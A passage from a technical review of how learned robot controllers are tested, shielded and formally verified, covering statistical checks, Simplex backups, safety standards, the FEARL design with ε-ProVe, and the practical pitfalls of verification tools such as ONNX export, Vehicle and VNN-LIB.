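1. Find a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable, according to an approximate model.
2. Train the network on a set of scenarios, each made up of a starting state and random disturbances.
3. Draw new scenarios from the region. If the network breaks a safety limit or scores too low in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and go back to step 2.
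4. If it passes, enlarge the region along one axis and repeat, until no axis can grow further.

Curcio and colleagues tolerate a failure rate of 1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing a worse controller. With a fixed sample size, this takes 459 runs without a failure, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. But a procedure that retrains after each failed check gets many attempts. If 50 unfit controllers in a row each had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent, so the confidence level has to allow for the number of attempts.

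The region over which the finished controllers passed was 6 times as large as the linear controller's certified region for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The difference between these figures comes mostly from the number of dimensions, four for the cart and 12 for the quadrotor. If the figures are ratios of volume, the region grew by an average of about 57 per cent along each axis in both cases.

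The team also trained four policies for each machine with SAC, a DRL algorithm, and variants of it designed for safety or stability. All of them failed the check even on the smaller region, with violations in about 3 to 14 per cent of runs for the cart and 5 to 48 per cent for the quadrotor. Their training rewards had levelled off, so the faults did not show in the learning curves. However, the comparison was uneven. For the quadrotor, the evolution strategy used up to 1,000 processor cores for at least 14 hours, while each DRL policy had about ten hours on one core and no counterexamples to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary DRL training leaves faults behind, but only weak evidence that DRL could not pass with the same help.

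On hardware, the team tested only the linear controller, which had a mathematical proof, and controllers that had passed the statistical check. The trials therefore can't show whether verified controllers fail less often than unverified ones. On the physical cart, starting 10 centimetres off target, the neural controller trained with noise settled in 58 control steps, compared with 953 for the linear one. The linear controller failed when a powerful fan blew at the quadrotor. It was the only controller with a mathematical proof, but the proof ignored disturbances and everything else the linear model leaves out.

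Passing the statistical check wasn't always enough either. Controllers from the first round of training passed it on the small region, yet one could not stabilise the cart, and neither of the two quadrotor controllers completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transferring a controller successfully to the physical machine. They may be right, but the later controllers had also had much more training. The 1 per cent limit also applies only to the simulator that supplied the runs.

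### Protection outside the policy

A manufacturer can enforce some limits without analysing the policy. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that must never exceed 0.8 metres per second. The motor drives can impose this limit whatever speed the policy outputs. ANYmal's collision layer is a runtime monitor that can halt the robot. ANYbotics' *ANYmal inspection solution capabilities* also lists several levels of emergency stop. The engineering firm Solcept helped develop ANYmal's safety electronics. Its *ANYmal highly mobile four legged robot* describes circuit design, failure analysis and checks against ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related controls.

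The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, goes further than a stop button. It has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple and well-understood backup, and a switch that transfers control to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older control laws of the 747.

For example, the wheeled robot needs 0.35 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. Its backup controller brakes, so the switch must act as soon as the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks to that distance. If the distance sensor, the switch and the brakes work, the robot will stop in time however large or strange the policy is.

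The backup should run on separate hardware if the policy is large. Grover and colleagues list operating system delays and competition for shared processors among the things that can destabilise a robot run by a large model. A backup on the same processor could respond late for the same reasons.

### What the rules require

Safety rules mostly follow the same approach. They set requirements for the functions that protect people and leave the rest of the controller to the manufacturer.

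| Rule | Applies to | Formal proof of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Not required |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning (2024) | Aviation in Europe; not binding | Accepted as possible evidence |

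ISO 10218 requires safety functions, such as the emergency stop, to be reliable enough for the risk they control. A common target is performance level d, which ISO 13849 defines as fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating this in a trial with 95 per cent confidence would take three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the components, the redundancy between them and the self-tests that detect faults. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its mistakes don't come from parts that wear out and the same input produces the same mistake every time.

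IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends formal proof as one technique for verifying software within a safety function at the two middle safety levels, and highly recommends it at the top level. A manufacturer can choose other techniques, and the recommendations date from 2010, before anyone used deep reinforcement learning on robots. NVIDIA, which takes part in this standards work, describes ISO/IEC TS 22440 as an emerging standard for functional safety and AI.

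*ROBOGATE* (2026), which proposes a simulation test for robot policies, finds that ISO 10218 and the related ISO/TS 15066 give limited guidance on validating learned policies. Even basic standards are scarce outside factories. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports "few, if any, applicable standards" for robots in public spaces. The people designing tests for a library robot settled on ISO/TS 15066 and a 2014 standard for personal care robots.

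The Machinery Regulation requires that a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. An ordinary industrial robot doesn't need this assessment, so manufacturers have a good reason to keep the learned network out of the safety function. It's unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving.

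The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, works similarly. It treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to December 2027 for other uses. Developers will have to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This wording fits statistical testing better than proof, although a developer could also submit a proof.

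### Proof as evidence in aviation

Aviation is more open to formal proof. Since 2011, the DO-333 supplement on formal methods has let developers of conventional aircraft software replace some tests with formal analysis. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence that a trained network is stable and meets its requirements.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried this in a project called ForMuLA and reported the results in 2023. Their network estimated the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor data, to advise on maintenance and not to control the aircraft. They used verifiers to check that small input changes could not alter the estimate much, and that the estimate did not rise as signs of wear increased. Both are properties of single outputs, and an engineer can write them down without modelling an aircraft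 in flight.

Damour and colleagues (2021) came closer to control in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They combined small collision avoidance networks with parts of the original look-up tables, which take over where the networks had not been shown to be adequate. This resembles Simplex, but the verifier's results determine in advance where the backup is needed. A robot policy, however, has no such table to use as a backup.

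### When a stop makes the proof unnecessary

The case for leaving the policy unverified is strongest for a robot arm behind a fence. If someone opens the gate, a switch cuts the power. Nobody can be within reach of the moving arm, so no output of the policy can make it hit a person. This argument holds for any network, however large, and the manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating the safety analysis. A proof about the policy would barely help protect people, and the manufacturer would have to redo it after every update.

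Without a fence, the safety argument depends on probabilities. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 runs, and the safety function misses one such move in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs once in 10 million runs. Testing would require 30 million runs without a dangerous move to show that the policy alone was this safe.

Independence matters as much here as in the trials. The racing car's lidar readings showed an open corridor where there was a reflective wall. A safety function that used the same lidar would have missed the wall at the same moment, so harm would occur almost as often as the policy's errors. A separate bumper switch would probably have helped a slow robot, but not a fast car.

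A stop protects people, but it does not make the robot useful. ANYmal's collision layer halted the first experimental algorithm in more than four out of ten difficult scenes. Each halt may have prevented a collision, but customers would not want to buy a robot that stopped so often. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, notes that overly cautious stops make industrial robots less efficient. A proof that the policy rarely or never triggers the stop could still help.

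### When stopping is dangerous

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. But a biped that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. The protected area around it therefore has to extend at least as far as the robot is tall.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that an early version of Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if the controller lost contact with it, which created a new hazard. Later versions have a separate onboard safety computer that intervenes if the main control system makes a bad decision.

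Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Until then, a controller still has to balance the robot. If only the learned policy can do so, the emergency stop depends on the component it is supposed to guard against.

Melonee Wise, then a senior manager at Agility, told Tech Briefs for *Safety in Motion* that existing standards do not cover the safety of humanoid robots. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, was in development for robots that must balance actively. The company's humanoid robot, Digit, has nevertheless passed an assessment by a recognised US test laboratory, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, which lists ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 among the standards Agility applies.

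A backup controller can reduce falls without eliminating them. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) introduces a method for training legged robots on hardware. In the underlying study, a recovery controller took over whenever the robot came close to falling, but the robot still fell a few times in just under two hours of training. That is a good result for a laboratory robot on a mat, but the same number of falls would not be acceptable for a heavy robot working among people in a warehouse.

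Drones have even fewer fallback options. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second, 10 metres up, cuts its motors, it falls for 1.4 seconds and hits the ground 14 metres further on at about 62 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. Cutting the motors can be acceptable over an empty field, but over a crowd the drone needs a backup that can keep flying it.

The quadrotor study by Curcio and colleagues shows how restrictive such a backup can be. If a Simplex design used the study's linear controller, which had a mathematical certificate, it would have to switch to that controller before the drone left the region where the controller is certified to recover. The neural controller works over a region 224 times as large, so the design would keep it from operating in most of that region. A less conservative certificate would help, but it would not change the result of the fan test, in which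 the certified controller failed in wind that the neural controllers withstood. Switching to the backup in that wind could have caused a crash.

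## Can the part responsible for safety be made small enough to verify?

A Simplex design confines a robot to states from which its backup can recover. Some researchers divide the controller differently. A large network interprets the camera image and the instruction, then a small network or a list of rules uses simple readings, such as lidar distances, to choose or filter the final action. Engineers have to analyse only the small part, but its readings must contain enough information to tell which actions are dangerous.

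### Switching off the shield where the policy is safe

Checking every action with a shield can take a lot of computing time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports results for five policies that moved a dot around obstacles. The shield prevented every collision and replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the policies' actions, but it made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long. None of the hundreds of policies that the team analysed obeyed the rules for every input, so choosing a different one would not have removed the need for a shield.

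The team therefore worked out in advance where they could leave the shield off. The program ε-ProVe divided the policy's possible inputs into boxes that seemed safe and boxes that did not. The verifier Marabou then checked the boxes that seemed safe, and the team reclassified any box where Marabou found a counterexample. This check took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors.

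About 60,000 unsafe boxes remained, too many to search before every action, so the team merged neighbouring ones. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of these boxes. The merged boxes include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, which wastes time but does no harm. It was active for 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield.

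On a simulated wheeled robot, the same approach reduced the slowdown from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. To save time, the team skipped the Marabou check for this robot and relied on ε-ProVe alone, which gives only a statistical guarantee. If ε-ProVe wrongly classes a box as safe, the shield stays off there and can miss an unsafe action that it would have caught had it run at every step.

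The time the method saves depends on what the shield has to do. The team tested a shield that had to check 1,000 formulas and compared its running time with that of networks with 32 or 64 neurons. The same shield would add little delay to a vision-language-action model, which needs far more time for each decision.

### Finding safe boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe, introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, runs the network on n random points in a box. If the network chooses a permitted action at every point, the program classes the box as safe. If it chooses a forbidden action at every point, the box is unsafe. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in two and tests each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. It does not count boxes that are still mixed at that size as safe.

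As in random testing, a box can pass by luck. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box is unsafe, the probability that all n points miss the unsafe part is below 0.995ⁿ, or about 1 in 42 million for 3,500 points. Each additional box adds another chance of a mistake, but even with 10,000 boxes, the confidence that none is more than 0.5 per cent unsafe is above 99.9 per cent.

The researchers compared these results with those of an exact method on a network with two inputs. Of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe classed as safe, 250 contained no unsafe inputs. In the other two, less than 0.05 per cent of the box was unsafe.

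### A small network that chooses every action

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends this approach to robots that follow written instructions. Its design, FEARL, has two modules. The controller, which can be any large model, condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers. The safety module uses this vector and readings from simple sensors to choose the action.

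The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons. In one version, the controller is based on SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters, while the safety module has about 2,000 parameters. The safety module chooses every action, whereas a Simplex backup takes over only in an emergency.

Nobody can predict the controller's output vector for every possible image, so the safety property has to hold for every vector it could produce, including those that result from misreading the scene. The controller ends with a tanh function, which keeps each number in the vector between −1 and 1, so the verifier has a finite range to cover.

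Suppose the controller passes the safety module a single context number, z, which is at most 1. Let c measure how close an obstacle ahead is, from 0 (nothing in range) to 1 (touching). The safety module chooses "forward" whenever z − 2c is positive, and the rule forbids "forward" when c is 0.9 or more. At that distance, z − 2c is at most 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the robot never drives forward near an obstacle, whatever the controller does. When nothing is in range, c is 0 and the choice depends only on z, so the controller can still steer the robot to its target.

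If z had no upper limit, a value of 3 would break the rule. The module would also break the rule if it used z − c, because z = 1 and c = 0.9 would give 0.1. Near obstacles, the module has to learn to give the sensors more weight than the context. It does not learn this perfectly, so Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe to find the inputs for which the module is safe and run a shield for the rest.

### Results in simulation

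The team tested FEARL on three simulated tasks. In the playground, a dot moves to a coloured circle. In the indoor task, a wheeled Stretch robot drives to a target in a room and senses obstacles with 11 lidar beams. This task has one version with a custom controller and one with SmolVLA. In the outdoor task, a four-legged Unitree GO2 walks to a target without leaving its area. The certified volume is the share of the safety module's inputs that ε-ProVe classified as safe.

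| Task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

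With the shield, no task had any violations. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the four rows, but with SmolVLA the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. If the violation rate is the share of runs with a violation, the shield prevented violations in about three of every 100 runs, at the expense of about 12 successes.

The shield replaced only 1.13 per cent of actions, or about six in a run of 500 steps. The robot may have become stuck because the policy kept steering it towards an obstacle and the shield kept turning it away. The shield's rules cover only collisions, so they would not prevent such a loop.

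The certified volume was a poor predictor of how often the shield had to act. The volume was larger for SmolVLA than for the custom indoor controller, but the shield replaced about nine times as many actions for SmolVLA. Like the violation rate, the volume weights all inputs equally, regardless of how often they occur.

The volume also includes inputs to which no rule applies. The indoor rules concern obstacles within 0.2 metres, but each beam can read up to 3 metres. If a rule applies only when every beam it lists reads that short, the five rules together cover about 1 per cent of possible scans, and a policy that ignored them would still count as safe on the other 99 per cent. If one short reading is enough, the rules cover about half of the scans. A certified volume is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the input space the rules cover.

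### Eighteen runs on a physical robot

The team also ran a version of the indoor policy on a physical Stretch robot, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The controller received a written instruction and the robot's position from a tracking system, but no overhead view of the room. ε-ProVe had certified 77.1 per cent of the safety module's inputs.

With the shield, the robot reached its target in 61.1 per cent of 18 runs and never collided. Without it, the robot reached the target equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. These percentages match 11 arrivals and five collisions in 18 runs. The shield therefore seems to have turned collisions into runs in which the robot neither collided nor reached the target.

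By the formula for failure-free trials, after 18 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Comparing the two sets of runs is more informative. If each set had 18 runs and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded set only about 2 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the shield helped, at least in this small area.

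This result is not evidence that verification helped, because Corsi and colleagues did not compare their selective shield with one that ran at every step, which should be at least as safe. Their shield acted in 7.8 per cent of steps, about seven times as often as in any of the simulations. They call this consistent with 22.9 per cent of the input space being uncertified. But how often a robot needs the shield depends on how much time it spends among uncertified inputs, so the rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 22.9 per cent.

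One incident did show an advantage of separating the two modules. When the tracking system reported a wrong position, the robot could no longer find its target, but it continued to avoid obstacles because the shield depends only on the lidar.

### Do the samples support the stated confidence?

For the physical robot, Corsi and colleagues used 100 points per box instead of 3,500. They report an error limit of 0.5 per cent and a confidence of 97.6 per cent. Under the sampling bound of ε-ProVe, these two figures are inconsistent with a sample of 100 points.

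If slightly more than 0.5 per cent of a box is unsafe, the chance that all 100 points miss the unsafe part is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. This leaves about 39 per cent confidence for a single box, and less with every additional box. To reach 97.6 per cent for one box, the team would have needed 745 points. With 100 points, they could have that confidence only that no more than about 3.7 per cent of the box is unsafe.

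The appendix does not resolve the discrepancy. It gives 3,500 points and 99.99 per cent confidence for the simulated tasks, but no calculation for the physical robot. The published settings do not establish the stated confidence. The true share of unsafe inputs may still be below 0.5 per cent, since ε-ProVe did much better than its limit in the exact comparison.

The simulation settings give a much stronger guarantee, though it also depends on the number of boxes. By the same bound, 3,500 points support 99.99 per cent confidence for up to about 4,200 boxes. The program could split each box up to 20 times in succession, which allows about a million boxes and would reduce the confidence to 97.5 per cent.

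### What half a per cent can hide

The property is supposed to hold for every context vector, but sampling allows exceptions in up to 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. The vectors the controller actually produces may occupy a much smaller share of that volume. In the custom indoor version, three of the 12 context numbers encode which of three targets the robot should approach. These three numbers always form one of three patterns, and randomly sampled points rarely come close to any of them. All the vectors in use could therefore lie within the 0.5 per cent that the guarantee doesn't cover.

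Corsi and colleagues account for this problem when they derive a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule. They multiply the 0.5 per cent by the certified volume and by the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the input space. The limit can be too loose to be useful. If each of the 23 inputs in the custom indoor version stays within half of its range, the robot visits only 1 in 2²³ of the input space. The highest density is then at least 8.4 million times the average, and the limit is far above 100 per cent.

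A sound verifier would leave no exceptions in the regions it proved safe. The safety module has 64 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, so it should be small enough for an exact check of single decisions. Its many context inputs would slow the check. But the 2024 study already combined ε-ProVe with Marabou, and the same combination would make FEARL's claim much stronger.

### When every action is forbidden

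A shield also needs a permitted action to switch to. In FEARL's indoor task, the robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One rule forbids turning left and driving forward if the beams 18 and 36 degrees to the left read 0.2 metres or less. Another forbids turning right and driving forward if the matching beams on the right read that low, so the robot has no permitted action when both rules apply.

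Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 21 centimetres away. Every beam reads more than 20 centimetres, so no rule applies, and the robot may drive forward. One step takes it about 6 centimetres closer. The beams at 18 degrees now read about 15.5 centimetres and those at 36 degrees about 18. Both rules apply, and together they forbid all three actions. The action set does not include a stop action, which would solve the problem for a wheeled robot.

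Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check for such gaps before deployment. Their program uses the rules and a model of the robot's motion to check whether, whatever the robot observes, at least one action satisfies all the rules, a property they call realizability. If the check fails, engineers have to change the rules or the robot's possible actions.

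Their shield can also include a rule against returning to the same region within a set number of steps, which could prevent the kind of loop that FEARL's collision rules allow. The shield must then store where the robot has been, and in general no program is guaranteed to finish checking rules that involve both memory and continuous values. Kim and colleagues therefore allow only rules whose relevant next values can be determined from the current state and the chosen action. This guarantees that the check finishes, but it limits the method to robots whose motion is predictable enough.

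Realizable rules can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves along a line and must never go below zero. The rule is that if its position x is below 1, its step a must be at least −1. At x = 0.5, this permits a step of −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. The correct condition is x + a ≥ 0.

### Shields that need no network verification

The shield by Kim and colleagues works without analysis of the policy. If the policy proposes a forbidden speed or turn, the shield substitutes the closest permitted action. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated wheeled robot. Without a shield, the robot's policy reached its target in 98.1 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent.

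Barrier functions offer another way to correct actions. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, use one for a Turtlebot 3 and a water-monitoring drone. If D is the distance to an obstacle and d the distance the robot must keep, the function is:

h = D² − d²

The filter lets h fall no faster than αh, where α is a chosen constant. For a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle a distance D away, this limits its speed to α(D² − d²)/(2D). With α = 1 per second and d = 0.3 metres, the limit is about 0.46 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, 0.16 at half a metre and zero at 0.3 metres. The robot slows gradually, whereas FEARL's rules have no effect until an obstacle is within 0.2 metres.

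The team used ε-ProVe's approach to find inputs for which the policy tended to collide, and took these into account when setting the distance d. They report no safety violations in their experiments, which included a physical robot. But the filter would work with any policy, and an engineer could instead set d from the robot's braking distance and sensor error. In *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, Long, Qian and colleagues (2020) build barrier functions from range readings as the robot moves through unknown surroundings, allowing for errors in the estimated distances.

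These methods still need a model of the robot's motion and a way to measure danger. According to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete tasks. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) uses an approximate model, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

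Verifying the network is less useful for the FEARL robots than it first appears. Checking five lidar rules takes only a handful of comparisons, so running the shield at every step would add very little computation. It would also protect against any mistakes in the certified boxes. Verification could still help a developer compare safety modules before deployment or find inputs for further training. But it saves time during operation only if looking up a box is faster than checking the rules, as it was with the 1,000 formulas.

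### Hazards the simple sensors miss

FEARL's safety module takes few inputs, which on the physical robot meant discarding most of the lidar data. The sensor takes 1,080 readings per turn, but the module receives 11 values, spaced 18 degrees apart, each the average of a few neighbouring readings. At a distance of half a metre, the gap between values is about 16 centimetres, so the module can miss a chair leg, as the Turtlebot could. Using the shortest reading in each 18-degree sector would also give 11 values but miss fewer obstacles. A rule-based shield could check every forward reading.

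The software also averages each value over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. Suppose a beam has been reading 3 metres and someone steps in front of it at 0.15 metres. With a five-scan average, the value is still 0.72 metres after four scans and takes half a second to fall below the 0.2-metre threshold. The averaging suppresses false readings, and the robot's top speed in simulation is only 0.25 metres per second, but the delay would matter more for a faster machine.

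If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum of 3 metres. A reflective wall can therefore register as open space, as it did with the racing car, and the shield would miss it too because it receives the same processed readings. Recording a missing reading as an obstacle would be safer, though the robot would then stop or turn more often than necessary.

Some dangers do not appear in lidar readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts a glass too close to the edge of a table. To recognise this danger, the robot has to identify the glass and the edge, which is the job of the large controller. Adding "fragile object" to the safety module's inputs would bring back the problem of the person detector, because the proof would depend on an unverified network.

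The proof also doesn't cover balance. In the outdoor task, the safety module sends the four-legged robot commands to walk forward, walk backward or turn. A separate learned policy converts each command into joint movements, with 25 updates in half a second. Corsi and colleagues assume that this policy always completes the movement. Their rules forbid the robot from walking towards the boundary when it is within 2 metres of it, but a robot that slips on a slope can still slide across the boundary without breaking any rule.

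## What must tools and their evaluation offer robot developers?

FEARL's safety module has only 64 neurons, but a verifier can't read it directly from the training program. A developer has to export the network to another file format, rewrite the safety rule in the units the network uses, choose a solver, and work out what the result means for the robot. A mistake at any of these steps can make the result useless even if the solver is correct, often without an error message.

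### Exporting the policy

Most verifiers read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format for moving networks between programs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. The verifier's proof applies to the exported copy, and most publications assume that it also holds for the original.

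ONNX does not define its operations precisely. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence, and refers to other software for the details of several others. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but it has not announced a release date.

A developer can at least run a few thousand recorded observations through both versions and compare the outputs. This should reveal swapped inputs or a missing layer, though it does not prove that the two versions are identical.

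The exported file may also leave out part of the controller. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used DRL library, has an export example that, according to its comments, omits the clipping and rescaling of actions. The library can also normalize each observation using a running mean and variance, which it stores outside the network.

Suppose a policy outputs a speed between −1 and 1, and the robot's software clips anything outside this range. If the raw network can output 1.4, a verifier will report a violation that can never reach the motors. The developer can avoid this by adding the clipping to the exported network, using two ReLUs:

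clip(a) = ReLU(a + 1) − ReLU(a − 1) − 1

Many DRL policies also add randomness to their actions during training. If the exported network outputs only the average action, a proof about that network holds for the robot only if the robot always takes the average action.

Some solvers do not accept the file. Of the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues list with results in the 2025 competition, two entered all 25 benchmarks, while nnenum entered 12 and CORA nine. Unsupported layers are probably only one reason for skipping a benchmark, since a team may also lack time. But toolmakers usually have to write new code for each type of layer. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, they typically write separate modules even for ReLU and leaky ReLU, which need almost the same code.

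The racing drone's policy uses leaky ReLU, so a tool might reject it even though the network is small. A developer can avoid this by replacing each leaky unit with two ordinary ReLU units, because leaky(z) = ReLU(z) − k·ReLU(−z), where k is the small slope for negative inputs. The new network computes the same function but has twice as many units.

### Metres and scaled numbers

A solver works with numbers that have no units. Suppose a lidar measures up to 3 metres, and the robot's software divides each reading by 3 before passing it to the network. An engineer who wants to check obstacles between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres ahead writes "0.135 to 0.185", but for this network those numbers correspond to 40.5 to 55.5 centimetres. The verifier may prove that the robot never drives towards an obstacle about half a metre away, without checking any of the distances the engineer intended.

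*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about a network's scaled numbers to proofs about the system around it. The paper's specification language, also called Vehicle, lets an engineer write a property in metres and state the scaling formula once. A compiler then translates the property into queries for the verifier Marabou.

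Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. It must satisfy this property whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

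−1.25 < c + 2s − r < 1.25

This property covers one decision, but it keeps the car on the road for any number of steps. In the model, the next position equals c + 2s − r, plus the change in wind speed, plus a correction for sensor error. The property keeps c + 2s − r between −1.25 and 1.25, the wind adds at most 1, and the correction is at most 0.75 because the current error counts twice and the previous one once. The total is less than 3 metres, half the width of the road. The next reading is therefore within 3.25 metres, so the property applies again at the next step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

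Before passing s and r to the network, the software adds 4 to each reading in metres and divides by 8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If a and b are the scaled readings, Marabou has to search that range for values that make c + 16a − 8b at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An engineer could easily get one of these numbers wrong, and a reviewer would struggle to notice. Vehicle calculates them automatically and converts counterexamples back to metres, so a = 0.9 becomes 3.2 metres from the middle of the road.

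Vehicle can express only what Marabou can check. It rejects non-linear rules, such as one that calculates the straight-line distance between two points from their coordinates. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario, and they don't report whether developers make fewer mistakes with Vehicle than without it.

The scaling formula in the specification is also only a copy of the one in the robot's software. If somebody changes the software to divide by 3.5 instead of 3, Vehicle will still accept the old proof. A developer could prevent this by having both programs read the formula from the same file.

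Yes-or-no inputs cause a related problem. A walking robot may represent foot contact as 1 and no contact as 0. If the property allows any number from 0 to 1, the verifier may return a counterexample with a contact value of 0.5, which never occurs. Restricting the input to 0 or 1 solves this, but the verifier then has 16 combinations to check for a robot with four feet.

### Writing the property

A property in VNN-LIB, the competitions' specification format, describes the forbidden behaviour, and the solver searches for an input that produces it. A developer might mistakenly write the wanted behaviour instead, such as "left or right scores higher than forward". If the policy always drives into the obstacle, the solver finds no such input and returns UNSAT, which the developer takes as proof that the policy is safe.

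Developers would catch this mistake by checking each new property on a policy known to violate it. They should also check it on a simple controller that satisfies it, because a property that every policy fails is no more useful than one that every policy passes.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so toolmakers implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also had no way to state whether a result should hold for exact numbers or for the rounded numbers a computer uses.

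The length of VNN-LIB specifications is less of a problem for small robot policies. Cordeiro and colleagues mention an image property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. A one-step Turtlebot property needs only about 20 conditions, with two bounds for each of the nine inputs and two comparisons between outputs.

Version 2.0 makes properties over several decisions easier to write. The Turtlebot team had to link copies of the network to look for a robot that turns right and then left forever. In the new format, a developer can declare two uses of the same network and link their inputs:

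```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input X real [9])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input U real [9])
  (declare-output V real [3]))
(assert (== U[0] X[1]))
(assert (== U[1] X[2]))
```

The last two lines specify that after a right turn, each lidar beam points where its neighbour pointed before. A complete property needs four more lines like these, along with conditions on the distances, the target and the chosen actions. The `equal-to` line declares that both uses refer to the same network, so the solver can reuse bounds from one for the other. Version 1.0 required developers to merge the copies into one ONNX file, which prevented the solver from reusing bounds this way and meant that the verified file was no longer the one the robot ran.

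A developer who writes `real` lets the solver ignore rounding. If the developer writes `float32` instead, the solver must account for the robot's 32-bit arithmetic, which many existing solvers cannot do.

A solver can support only part of version 2.0. Roy and colleagues defined a command-line interface through which a solver can report, for example, that it accepts only one network per query. They also wrote that several leading teams had committed to the new format. But three benchmarks available only in this format were not in the main track in 2026, so support may still have been limited.

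The new format also has no units, and its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. Properties about how a robot moves when it turns usually need sines and cosines as well. A power grid benchmark for version 1.0 got around the same problem by putting the trigonometric functions inside the network file, but this works only with solvers that can handle them.

### Running the solver and replaying its answer

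Competition results come from people who know their tools well. Kaulen and colleagues report that entrants chose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, and one team, NNV, adapted its method to each benchmark. A robot developer may not know which settings to change after a timeout. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, needs no tuning, and this may matter more to a newcomer than a few extra solved instances. Licences can also be an obstacle, since four of the seven tools used commercial software, either Gurobi or MATLAB.

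Robot developers can't take every "unsat" answer as proof that no violation exists. SobolBox, another 2025 entrant, samples a network's inputs and improves the most extreme results by local search. It can answer "unsat" when it finds no violation, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

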